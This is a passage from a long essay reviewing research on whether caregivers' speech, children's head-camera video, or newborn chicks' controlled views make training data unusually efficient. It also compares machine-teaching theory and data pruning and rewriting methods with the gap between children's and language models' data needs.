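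These rewards are crude substitutes for a caregiver, because a single number from another language model contains none of the information in a caregiver's response. A parent who hears "cup" may hand over the cup, ask which one, or say "Yes, that's your cup, and it's empty." The child learns whether the word was understood and, if the parent speaks, also hears a correct sentence about something the child cares about at that moment.

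The sound of child-directed speech could matter more than the dialogue, since the exaggerated voice is its most distinctive part. In 2020, Lieke Gelderloos and colleagues trained models to match recorded speech to its meaning, without marking the word boundaries. According to Padovani and colleagues' summary, child-directed speech helped the models early in training, but those trained on adult-directed speech eventually performed better on new material.

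If that result holds up, child-directed speech may be useful mainly early in language learning, which would fit with adults' gradual return to ordinary speech as a child grows. But this experiment couldn't measure the benefit of holding an infant's attention, because the models had no preference for lively voices and couldn't ignore dull ones.

### Everything a transcript leaves out

Defenders of the caregiver view can accept nearly all these results. A transcript of "Here's your cup" omits the parent's voice and gaze, the cup, and the child reaching for it. Text is also already divided into words, so a model gains nothing from the short utterances and pauses that might help an infant find where words begin and end.

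Some features of child-directed speech may help only a learner with a child's limitations. Variation sets, in which a parent rewords the same message several times in a row, may mainly help an infant who would otherwise forget the first sentence. Haga and colleagues tested whether artificial variation sets, written by another model, help GPT-2. When they trained it only on these sets, with the sentences of each set joined together, it scored 57.8% on BLiMP. It scored 61.7% when the same sentences were scattered. Another method of keeping related sentences close together beat scattering them by only half a point. GPT-2 goes through its training text several times and updates its weights after every batch, so it depends less on immediate repetition.

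Feng and colleagues took their 2024 results as support for the idea that children learn much more efficiently from data. This is possible, but the experiment tested only written words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* offers two interpretations of such results. Child-directed speech may be no more informative than adult text, in which case children must learn differently from models. Or children may respond to something that models cannot detect in a transcript, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

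The first interpretation would be hard to reject if models that received the missing input still gained nothing from child-directed speech. No experiment has yet supplied all of that input together. Experiments that added sound or feedback separately had disappointing results, but they used small models, artificial rewards and tests that mostly measured grammar.

The results do rule out a simple version of the caregiver view, in which parents' choice of words explains most of the data gap. Current models learn about as much grammar from film subtitles or a varied mixture of text as from the same amount of child-directed speech, and often more. If caregivers greatly reduce the data children need, they must do so largely through how and when they speak, and through what the child can see and touch at the time.

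## Whether a child's view is better training data for vision models

If children select good data, a model should learn more from their head-camera video than from the same amount of adults' video. Some experiments have found this. But standard models learn much less from children's video than from ordinary photographs.

### The same toys seen by toddlers and parents

*Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (Bambach, Crandall and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence for the child's view. In the study, 26 toddlers each played with a parent in a room with 24 toys on the floor, for an average of seven and a half minutes. Toddler and parent both wore head cameras and eye-trackers. The researchers kept the frames in which the wearer was looking at a toy, cropped them around the point of gaze and blurred them towards the edges to mimic human vision. They then trained one set of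 networks to name the toys from the toddlers' views and another from the parents' views, and tested both on 3,072 clean photographs of the same toys.

The networks trained on toddlers' views did better at every crop size. One reason is that toys appear larger in toddlers' views. Most toys the parents looked at filled less than a tenth of the image, while many of those the toddlers looked at filled more than a fifth. When Bambach and colleagues split the toddlers' images in half by toy size, the half with larger toys was better for training.

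Toddlers also saw each toy in more varied ways. Training on a very varied set of their images worked better than training on a set of very similar ones, but a random sample of the same size worked better than either. Toddlers' natural mixture of many similar views and a few unusual ones therefore seems useful in itself.

The comparison favoured the toddlers in some ways. They supplied about a fifth more frames than the parents, and the test photographs showed each toy close up, as toddlers tend to see toys. The networks had also already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and they received the toy's name with every frame. The experiment therefore shows that toddlers' views help a pretrained network learn from labelled frames, but not that they help a child learn to see.

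Ramirez and colleagues tested the mixture with small training sets made from computer-generated objects and animal faces, using neither children's video nor an already trained network. In some sets a few individuals dominated, as they do in infants' views, while in others of the same size every individual appeared equally often. Networks trained on the unbalanced sets were about four percentage points better at recognising new individuals. The gain is small, but engineers would usually expect networks trained on the more diverse sets to do better.

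### Starting with the youngest infants

Infants' views change as they grow, so the order of the data might also matter. For *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues took about 40 hours of head-camera video from each of three age groups (2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months). Their main model learned by filling in hidden parts of short clips. It trained in three stages, each on about 13 hours of video from one group. To test the model, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise actions and the movements of toys.

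After one stage, the model that had started with video from the youngest infants did best, ahead of models that had started with the oldest infants, a mixture of ages or adults' video from the same type of camera. After all three stages, training from youngest to oldest gave the best results and the reverse order gave the worst, although both models had seen video from the same three groups.

Sheybani and colleagues tested whether the advantage arose because the youngest infants' views are simple and change slowly. They repeated the training with single frames instead of clips, with frames that all had about the same amount of edge, or with both restrictions. Each version reduced the difference between the two training orders, so slow, simple views seem to explain much of the benefit of starting with the youngest infants' views.

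The benefit was smaller with two other training methods, and it shrank as the models trained for longer. Since a model can train for longer on the same video, the natural order may mainly save computing time rather than data. That saving would still matter to an infant, who sees each moment only once. Ordering conversations by the child's age did not help GPT-2, but the transcripts included very little speech from infants' first months, when the visual data seem most useful.

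### Imitating the infant's eye

Infants' vision is blurred at first and gradually sharpens, which acts as a kind of curriculum. Engineers can imitate this without recordings of children by blurring ordinary photographs early in training. Networks that learn from sharp photographs tend to rely on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. Blurring removes much of the texture but leaves the overall shape.

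According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), training modelled on the development of human eyesight makes a network rely more on shape and cope better with altered images. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) also aims at robustness. A robust model can still recognise a cup in a noisy or distorted picture, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer pictures to learn what a cup is. This work therefore supports the idea that poor early eyesight is useful more than the idea that it explains children's data efficiency.

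Gaze is easier to connect with learning from limited data because it picks out part of each scene. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) cropped toddlers' head-camera video around the point where each child was looking. They trained a model on the unlabelled crops by making its internal description of the scene change slowly over time, and found that the toddlers' way of looking helped the model recognise objects from different angles.

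In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) cropped video from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of adults' head-camera footage, around the point of gaze. Cropping raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 49.0% to 50.6%. Accuracy at telling breeds of cats and dogs apart rose much more, from 34.9% to 47.6%. On two easy tests with only ten categories each, cropping made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it removed background that helps identify the object, such as the water around a boat.

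The people wearing the cameras were adults, so their gaze can't explain why children learn more efficiently than adults. Eye-trackers recorded where they looked in only 45 hours of the video, and software predicted it for the rest. An engineer could therefore get this benefit without studying children.

Some features of the eye may make little difference. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* trained a video model to fill in the regions that fall in a person's blind spots or outside central vision. On objects from the child's own video, this model scored 57.3%, slightly below the 58.8% of a model trained to fill in random patches, but it did better on a separate set of toys.

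### Children's video against photographs

Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, trained DINOv2, a leading method for learning from images without labels, separately on BabyView's head-camera video from children, on SAYCam, an older collection from three children, and on Ego4D. The table compares these models with ones trained on photographs that people had selected. The tests, in order, are naming the object in an ImageNet photograph, judging distances indoors, and labelling each region of a picture.

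| Training images | Objects named correctly | Error in judging distance | Score for labelling regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| SAYCam | 52.5% | 0.52 | 21.1 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% | 0.53 | 22.0 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3% | 0.51 | 22.8 |
| Ego4D (adults) | 54.4% | 0.53 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 77.6% | 0.46 | 34.7 |
| Larger selected collection | 84.5% | 0.31 | 44.5 |

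The ImageNet model had an unfair advantage on the first test because it had trained on the same kind of photograph. But it also scored higher on the other two tests, which used different images. It had trained on 1.4 million pictures, compared with about 8 million frames from SAYCam.

More video of the same kind would not help much. Adding the second half of BabyView to a training set of SAYCam and the first half left the score for naming objects unchanged at 53.3%. Extrapolating from smaller samples, Long and colleagues estimated that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of such video, the waking experience of over 600 four-year-olds, to match people or the ImageNet model.

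Adults' video had the same problem, so the difficulty lies in everyday video generally, not just in children's. A head camera mostly records cluttered rooms, often blurred by movement, while a photographer usually puts one object in the middle of the picture. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cite a study in which models learned more from a tenth of ImageNet than from 200 hours of head-camera video. In the terms used for infants' data, ImageNet is heavily preprocessed, and DINOv2 seems to depend on that preprocessing.

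It is harder to say whether a child's view is better training data than an adult's. The model trained on SAYCam's 476 hours did nearly as well as when it was trained on 3,670 hours of adults' video, which could mean that children's video is several times more useful per hour. But if doubling the amount of video hardly improves a model, a small collection will do nearly as well as a large one, whoever's view it shows. Both collections of children's video also start when the children were about five or six months old, so they leave out the early months that were most useful to Sheybani and colleagues' models.

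The naming test is a poor measure of what young children know, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. ImageNet has a thousand categories, including sea snakes, and no toddler could name them all. A model might fail this test and still have learned what a toddler learns about space, movement and solid objects.

### Matching words to what the child sees

Video should be especially useful for learning words, because a head camera may well record the cup that a transcript leaves out.

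In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model called CVCL on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from one SAYCam child. It learned to represent a sentence and a picture similarly if they came from the same moment and differently if they didn't. After enough pairs, "cup" should end up closer to pictures of cups than to pictures of cats. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data from all three SAYCam children. The method worked for each child and with several types of model.

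These models went through the video in random order, up to 400 times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on one child's recordings in the order the child lived them. Their test requires the model to match a word to one of four pictures, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Training on one child's video | Correct choices |
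|---|---|
| Random order, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| In order, one pass | 27.5% |
| In order, with repeated training on stored examples | 36.4% |
| In order, with Jiang and colleagues' method | 43.4% |

Their method divides the video into events of about three minutes, trains on pictures alone as well as on pairs of pictures and sentences, and repeatedly reuses stored examples. It did far better than a single pass without these additions, but the default version could store up to 60% of the video. Limiting the stored pictures to 12% of the video lowered its score by more than six points. For this kind of model, the order of a child's experiences hinders learning rather than helping it.

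Even the best of these models may have learned less than their scores suggest, because the test pictures come from the same child's video. A model that has learned to recognise the family cat can score well without being able to recognise cats in general.

*EgoBabyVLM* sets a harder test with new pictures, some of them cartoons, and a choice between two answers. The study trained the same models on four collections of similar size. To measure how well the words in each collection matched the pictures, it used a separate model to rate how well each sentence fitted the picture from the same moment, then compared these ratings with those for random pairs. A score of 0 means that the real pairs fit no better than random ones, and 1 means that the two sets of ratings don't overlap. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two types of model.

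| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.01 | 53.6% |
| Ego4D (adults) | 0.02 | 50.8% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.92 | 66.5% |
| The same, with 75% of captions shuffled | not given | 61.2% |
| The same, with all captions shuffled | not given | 48.8% |

The models learned almost nothing about words from BabyView. Parents often talk about things that are out of view, such as something they have just put away or are about to fetch. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) also found that what infants hear seldom matches what they see at that moment.

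The researchers conclude that the poor match is what limits the models, since accuracy fell steadily as they shuffled more of the captions. But a model still scored 61.2% when three-quarters of its captions were attached to the wrong picture. Either far fewer than a quarter of the sentences in BabyView describe what is in view, or something else about the video, such as clutter or blur, also lowers accuracy.

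Pictures didn't help the models learn language, either. After training on BabyView's words and pictures together, the text part of one model fell from 72.4% to 71.4% on language tests, and the text part of the other fell from 58.8% to 54.6%.

Infants learn words from this kind of experience, so they must be using something the models lack. They can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger and connect a word with a cup they saw a minute ago. Both abilities belong to the learner, but the first depends on a parent who looks and points.

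### The Zero-shot World Model

The methods that did badly on children's video were mostly developed for photographs and captions. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on BabyView with a method designed to learn how things move. "Zero-shot" means the model can do a task without further training or examples of that task.

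The model learns from pairs of frames taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is divided into 1,024 small square patches. The model sees the whole of the first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, and has to predict the rest of the second. If *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the two frames, *m* is the set of visible patches from the second and Ψ is the model, training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

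‖*f*<sub>2</sub> − Ψ(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *m*)‖²

If the frames show a hand moving a cup, the first frame shows what the cup looks like but not where it is going. The hundred or so patches from the second frame show where a few parts of the scene have gone, but they are too sparse to show what the cup looks like. To predict the whole second frame, the model has to take the cup's appearance from the first frame and its movement from the patches. It therefore learns to treat appearance and movement separately, without labels for either.

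The researchers then extract what the model knows in three steps:

1. They make a small change to the input, such as moving one patch of the cup.
2. They compare the model's new prediction with its prediction for the unchanged input.
3. They combine the differences into an answer, such as an outline of the cup.

If the model predicts that the handle and rim will move with the patch while the table stays put, the patch, handle and rim belong to one object. The other abilities use variations on this procedure.

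| Ability | How the researchers read it off | Result after training on BabyView |
|---|---|---|
| Following movement | Mark a point and see where the mark goes | Competitive with models trained on labelled examples for real video, slightly worse for simulated video |
| Judging depth | See how far points shift between two viewpoints | Over 90% correct about which of two points is farther away |
| Finding objects | Move one patch and see what moves with it | Similar to some models trained on human-drawn outlines, below the best |
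| Simple physics | Move a hand and predict what happens to the objects it touches | Close to 100% in almost every category |

Aw and colleagues used 868 hours of video from, by their count, 34 children. At ten waking hours a day, that is about three months of experience. A model trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. Those hours amount to less than two weeks of experience, although the child recorded them between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

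Another version was trained on the single child's video once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes to a day. It did about as well. Jiang and colleagues' word-learning models had done much worse when trained in a single ordered pass, so this weakness seems to depend on the method and the task rather than being an unavoidable result of learning from experiences in order.

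The model's abilities are narrower than the word "physics" suggests. It predicts less than half a second ahead. The physics test doesn't measure whether the model treats a hidden cup as still existing, and a prediction passes if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. The model also learns no named categories. It can find the edges of a cup but can't identify it as a cup or group it with other cups. Aw and colleagues had no matching tests of children, so they compared the model mainly with other models.

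### Good data or a good method

The comparisons by Aw and colleagues mostly support the view that their results come from an excellent way of learning from children's video, rather than from the video being excellent training data.

The researchers first kept the data the same and changed the method. V-JEPA 2, the video model built on LeCun's approach, came close to 100% on the physics test after its usual training on internet-scale video, but not after they trained it on BabyView. A version of their own model that hid equal shares of both frames also did much worse when trained on the same BabyView video.

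They also kept the method the same and changed the data. One model trained on about 670 hours of varied internet video, and another on about 7,000 hours from several sources. The model trained on BabyView's children's video retained most of their performance. Children's video was nearly as good as more varied video, but showed no sign of being better. None of the three collections consisted only of adults' head-camera video, so the experiment doesn't compare the child's view with the adult's.

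The procedure for getting answers from the model mattered as much as its training. When the new procedure was replaced with a standard one, which matches similar-looking points in the two frames, the model was only about as good as other leading models that learn without labels. It beat DINOv3 at following movement and judging depth but was worse at finding objects. The new procedure, in turn, worked well only with a model that had learned to separate movement from appearance.

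Aw and colleagues accept that their model's procedures for extracting motion, depth and objects are built in, and compare them to circuits that evolution might have wired into the brain. Such procedures are short enough to fit in a genome. The model learns everything else, including all the details of particular scenes, from the video. The researchers see this as a challenge to the view that infants are born with extensive knowledge of objects.

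A defender of inborn knowledge could reply that the researchers supplied some of the most important knowledge. Their procedure for finding objects treats things that move together as parts of one object, and psychologists who believe in core knowledge credit infants with much the same principle. The model had to learn from the video which things move together, but it didn't have to learn that moving together makes them one object.

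The Zero-shot World Model therefore weakens the case that children's visual data must be special. A suitable learner can learn a good deal about movement and space from an ordinary record of one child's life. But the model doesn't attempt to recognise kinds of object, so it hasn't closed the gap that Long and colleagues found in that task.

### Chicks and models with the same views

Even 868 hours of video leave out most of what the children saw, so no experiment with children can ensure that the child and the model have the same data. Matching the data is much easier with newborn chicks. As *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything they see from the moment they hatch.

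Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and like to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the object from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time near the object they knew, even when the new angle made it look quite different.

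*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) recreated the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images of what a virtual chick would have seen as it moved around. It used these images to train vision transformers, a type of network often said to need huge amounts of data. The networks learned without labels, by giving similar descriptions to images less than a third of a second apart. They then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did.

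Convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that nearby parts of a picture belong together, did about seven points better than the transformers. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) had already found that convolutional networks could learn the task from a chick's views. Since both types of network learned from the same images, the seven-point difference must come from the learner, and the built-in assumption is a likely reason.

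The models had some help that the chicks didn't. To get an answer from a trained network, Pandey and colleagues added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 angle ranges. The chicks got no labels and hadn't seen the second object before the test. The networks still matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on labelled images from only one range, and a version with no labels did better than chance. Real chicks also choose where to go and what to look at, while the networks learned from whatever the virtual chick happened to see.

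No caregiver prepared the chicks' data, and there was hardly anything in the chamber to choose from. But the chicks could walk around the object and tilt their heads, so they saw a great many different images of it. How efficient they look therefore depends on whether one counts objects or images. The 2021 paper on modelling chicks describes their learning as "one-shot" because they saw a single object. Pandey and colleagues assume instead that the brain learns from about ten images a second, which gives a chick 430,000 images on its first day and about three million in its first week. Each transformer went through its 80,000 images 100 times, or eight million in all. On that count, the chick and the machine needed similar amounts of visual data to learn what one object looks like.

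## How much data a good selection can save

Child-directed speech reduced the data BabyBERTa needed by at most a factor of seven compared with Wikipedia, while the data gap is a factor of ten thousand to a million. But parents don't choose their words to suit BabyBERTa, and they aren't perfect teachers of children either. We can use learning theory to calculate how much data a perfect teacher could save. Depending on the task, the saving ranges from nothing to more than the whole data gap.

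### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a toddler can carry a cup without spilling if it is filled below a certain level, but always spills above that level. The level is measured from 0 for an empty cup to 1 for a full one. A learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001 from examples, each giving the level of one cup and whether it spilled.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of learning a cut-off like this. If the levels are random, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the fullest cup that didn't spill and the emptiest that did. With a thousand examples, neighbouring levels are about 0.001 apart on average, so the learner needs on the order of a thousand examples to locate the cut-off that precisely.

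A learner needs about 3,000 random examples to be 95% sure of finding the cut-off to within 0.001. Suppose it guesses that the cut-off is the level of the emptiest cup that spilled. The guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no example fell within the 0.001 just above the cut-off. Each example misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so *n* examples all miss it with probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000.

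A learner that can choose the levels needs only 10 examples. It tries a half-full cup, then one that is a quarter or three-quarters full, depending on the result. Each trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials divide it by 1,024. Researchers call this active learning.

A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples. If the cut-off is 0.62, the teacher shows a cup at 0.6195 that stays dry and one at 0.6205 that spills. Any answer that fits both is within 0.001 of the truth.

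| Accuracy required | Random examples, for 95% confidence | Learner's own questions | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 20 | 2 |

The teacher therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 15 at the lowest accuracy, 1,500 at the middle one and 1.5 million at the highest. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule for the first two methods: the number of random examples needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of questions the learner must ask grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). The savings are large only when the learner needs great precision. A toddler who only has to know that very full cups spill could learn it from a few random accidents.

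A learner that asks its own questions needs 300 times less data to reach an accuracy of 0.001. A child who can fill and tip the cup could get most of the benefit of well-chosen data without a teacher, which gives some support to the view that children select their own data.

The teacher's two examples contain more information than their number suggests. Picking out one of a thousand possible levels takes about 10 bits. The active learner gets those bits from ten yes-or-no answers, while the teacher conveys them through the exact levels of two cups. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message, with the learner's algorithm as the decoder. Even the best teacher has to send as much information as the learner needs to find out. For example, someone has to say each word at least once, however well a parent chooses the occasion.

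### When teaching saves nothing

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how far teaching can help with a given set of possible rules. For each rule, take the smallest set of examples that fits that rule and no other. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets, or in symbols

TD(*C*) = max<sub>*c*</sub> min<sub>*T*</sub> |*T*|

where *C* is the set of possible rules, *c* is one of them, and *T* is a set of examples that singles out *c*. The teacher has to succeed with every learner whose answer fits the examples. Otherwise teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing in advance that, say, a half-full cup means rule number 12.

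This standard is so strict that the teaching dimension can be infinite. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out that this happens if *C* contains every cut-off between 0 and 1 and the learner must find the right one exactly. However close the teacher's two cups are, other cut-offs fit between them. Two examples are enough only if the learner is known to put the cut-off halfway between them, as some standard classifiers do.

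Suppose there are 100 cups, of which at most one leaks. If cup 37 leaks, the teacher only has to show the learner that cup. But if none leaks, the teacher has to show all 100, because any cup left out might be the leaky one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, and even the best teacher saves no examples compared with a learner who tries the cups one by one.

Goldman and Kearns prove that this is the worst case for any set of rules, and that removing a single possibility is enough to fix this. If the learner knows beforehand that exactly one cup leaks, one example is always enough, which saves 99 examples that no selection of data could have saved.

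Languages contain similar problems. A child who has learned to add "-ed" to verbs can't rule out that some verb it hasn't heard is irregular, and a parent can't show that there are no more exceptions without going through every verb. But a learner needs that much data only to be certain. A learner who has tried 30 random cups and found no leak can guess that none leaks, and will seldom be wrong about the next cup. Children also get by with rules that nearly always work.

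### What the teacher has to know

*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) states that the huge savings depend on the teacher knowing both the truth and the inner workings of the learner.

Zhu and colleagues show how much the second condition matters. Suppose the rule is "double the number", and the teacher shows that 1 becomes 2. A learner that fits the best straight line through zero gets a slope of 2, which is right. Many machine-learning methods also penalise steep slopes, to avoid reading too much into a few examples. With a typical penalty, the learner gets a slope of 1. The teacher can then teach the correct rule with one example only by showing that 1 becomes 4, which is false. If the teacher doesn't know the size of the penalty, no finite set of examples will teach the rule exactly.

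A teacher can partly make up for such ignorance by testing the learner and adjusting. Parents do something like this when they ask "Where's your cup?" and see what the child picks up. They also meet the first condition for language, since they speak it, even if few could state its rules. But nobody knows enough about how a child generalises to work out the ideal examples.

Even a teacher who met both conditions might not find the best training set. Goldman and Kearns show that finding it is equivalent to a standard computing problem, covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, for which no fast general method is known. The calculations show that excellent training sets exist for some tasks, but not that a parent or an engineer could find one.

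A learner that knows it has a teacher can need even fewer examples. With the 100 cups, such a learner could see one sound cup and conclude that none leaks, because a helpful teacher would have shown it the leaky one. The teaching set shrinks from 100 examples to one, although the cups and the teacher are the same. Zhu and colleagues observe that in the vast majority of cases studied, the learner doesn't expect to be taught. Standard training also treats a language model's examples as a random sample. If the theory of natural pedagogy is right, infants could learn much more from a parent's choices than a language model can from a transcript of them.

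### Throwing examples away

Engineers try to achieve some of these savings through data pruning, ranking training examples and discarding the less useful ones. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that cutting a model's error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, because most additional examples repeat what the model has already learned.

The theory concerns a simple classifier that learns to imitate another. If the examples are ranked perfectly, and engineers discard a larger share as the pool of data grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. The ranking has to come from a model that is already partly accurate. If that model's dividing line is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24% of the data eventually stops helping. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Selection can therefore reduce the data by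 a factor of about four in the long run with the first model, and about two with the second.

In practice, Sorscher and colleagues could discard 20% of ImageNet's photographs without hurting a model trained to classify them. Half of the photographs were enough to prepare a model for an easier task, sorting small pictures into ten categories. The largest saving came with a model that had already trained on a bigger collection of photographs. It needed only a tenth of the new task's examples to do as well as it did with all of them, but that figure leaves out the data from its earlier training.

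*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, reports that pruning methods that score examples individually are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, because performance drops sharply.

The best examples to keep also depend on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues found that a learner with plenty of data does better with hard examples, while a learner with little does better with easy ones because it hasn't yet learned the basics. A child has little data, so parents' use of short sentences about familiar things may be sensible, even if an AI company with trillions of tokens would be right to prefer harder examples.

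### Making the text simpler

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) is the best-known attempt to give a machine a child's vocabulary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Each story had to include three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500, to keep the stories varied. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from these stories to write several paragraphs of fluent English, and they often continue such a story better than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

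This saving is in the size of the model, on one narrow task, and it doesn't show how much data simple language saves. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) puts the collection at 480 million tokens, or about 370 million words, which is six times the upper estimate of what a five-year-old has heard. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the stories, had also learned English from enormous amounts of ordinary text.

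Simple wording may not explain the benefit either. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, dispute the idea that text is easy for a small model to learn from because it is easy to read.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, tested simplicity more directly. They took 2 billion tokens of educational web pages, had a language model rewrite each paragraph in plainer words and shorter sentences, and trained identical models on the two versions. After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the models scored about the same. Without that further training, models trained on the plain text did better on grammar tests, while those trained on the original did better on world knowledge and on keeping track of things mentioned earlier. The plain version was about 15% shorter, so simplification reduced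 the amount of text needed by a factor of 1.2 at best.

### Rewriting and inventing text

Larger savings come from rewriting web pages in forms that are easier to learn from. For *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI used models to rephrase web documents, making them more varied and denser in information. A model trained on the result learned 7.7 times as fast as one trained on RedPajama, an open collection of web pages and other text, but only 2.7 times as fast as one trained on an earlier set of rewritten pages. DatologyAI earns its money by preparing data, so it has an interest in reporting large gains.

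Rewriting can also help when no more text is available. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models a tenth of the text that would normally suit their size. A second model rewrote this text, for example by turning a passage about the origin of a forecasting method into a question and answer. Whenever the first model stopped improving, the researchers retrained the second to focus on what the first had not yet learned, and penalised it for adding anything that wasn't in the source. They then worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same scores. This was 3.4 to 5.2 times the equivalent amount for a model trained repeatedly on the original text alone.

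In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their own model to write extra training text. They found pairs of related documents in the original text, taught the model to produce one of each pair from the other, and used it to write 75 billion tokens of new documents from a collection of 10 billion. Adding these raised average accuracy on six question-answering tests by 2.32 points, while having 20 times as much real text raised it by 5.54 points. Yang and colleagues note that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. On that assumption, the smaller gain, which is 42% of the larger one, corresponds to having about 3.5 times as much real text. However, 15% of the new documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones.

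Training first on data that contain no language can also reduce the total data a model needs. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on 164 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells repeatedly change state according to the states of their neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so a model had to infer the rule from the pattern to predict what came next. The models then learned language from up to 1.6 times fewer tokens than models trained from scratch, even counting the pattern tokens. The patterns also prepared models for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did.

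Lee and colleagues think the models learned a general skill of inferring hidden rules and tracking what depends on what. If so, the patterns gave them something much like a prior. An infant might inherit the same skill and not need such patterns.

The table compares these savings with one that came from improving the learner. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) kept the training text unchanged but used larger models, stronger safeguards against overfitting and several models in combination.

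| What the researchers changed | Task | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded easy photographs (Sorscher and colleagues) | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 1.25 times |
| The same, with an experienced model | Sorting small pictures into ten categories | 10 times, extra data only |
| Simplified the wording (Velasco and Roque) | Seven language-understanding tasks | 1.2 times at best |
| Rephrased web pages (*BeyondWeb*) | General benchmarks | 2.7 to 7.7 times |
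| Rewrote text to suit the model (Yu and Xiong) | Nine tests of common sense, language and knowledge | 3.4 to 5.2 times |
| Wrote related documents (Yang and colleagues) | Six question-answering tests | about 3.5 times (estimate) |
| Trained on patterns first (Lee and colleagues) | Predicting web text, mathematics and code | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Improved the learner (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | Predicting web text | 5.2 times |

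No saving exceeds a factor of ten, and improving the learner helped about as much as the best rewriting. The savings should not be multiplied together, because several of the methods remove the same waste. Even if they were, the largest figures for pruning, rewriting and patterns would give a factor of only about 120, and the smallest estimate of the data gap is some 80 times larger.

Some of the savings are also smaller than they look when the model is compared with a child. Yang and colleagues' model needed less *distinct* text, but it still processed 200 billion tokens, including 12 passes through the real documents. And where an existing language model does the rewriting, the count leaves out that model's own training data. Yang and colleagues warn that the benefit of such text soon levels off as the model trained on it approaches the ability of the model that wrote it.

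Selection saves these models far less data than the factor of 1,500 for the cup, partly because they have much more to learn. A cut-off is a single number, while the models have to learn a language and a great many unconnected facts, each of which has to appear somewhere in the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that rewriting pages in the structured formats of teaching material worked better than paraphrasing them, but that models still needed original web text for common sense and variety. Engineers also can't choose examples as a perfect teacher would, because nobody can write down what the finished model should contain. Someone may yet develop a method that finds much better examples, but existing methods come nowhere near closing the gap.

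### Machines don't get raw data

Developers filter and order the text they train machines on, as they did for Solar Open 2, though people often picture a child with helpful parents and a machine with the raw internet. Even before that, writers had prepared the text in a way that nobody prepares a video of a kitchen. Nearly all the text on the internet was written by someone who wanted a reader to understand something. The writer picked a subject, left out most of what could be said about it, and put the rest in order.

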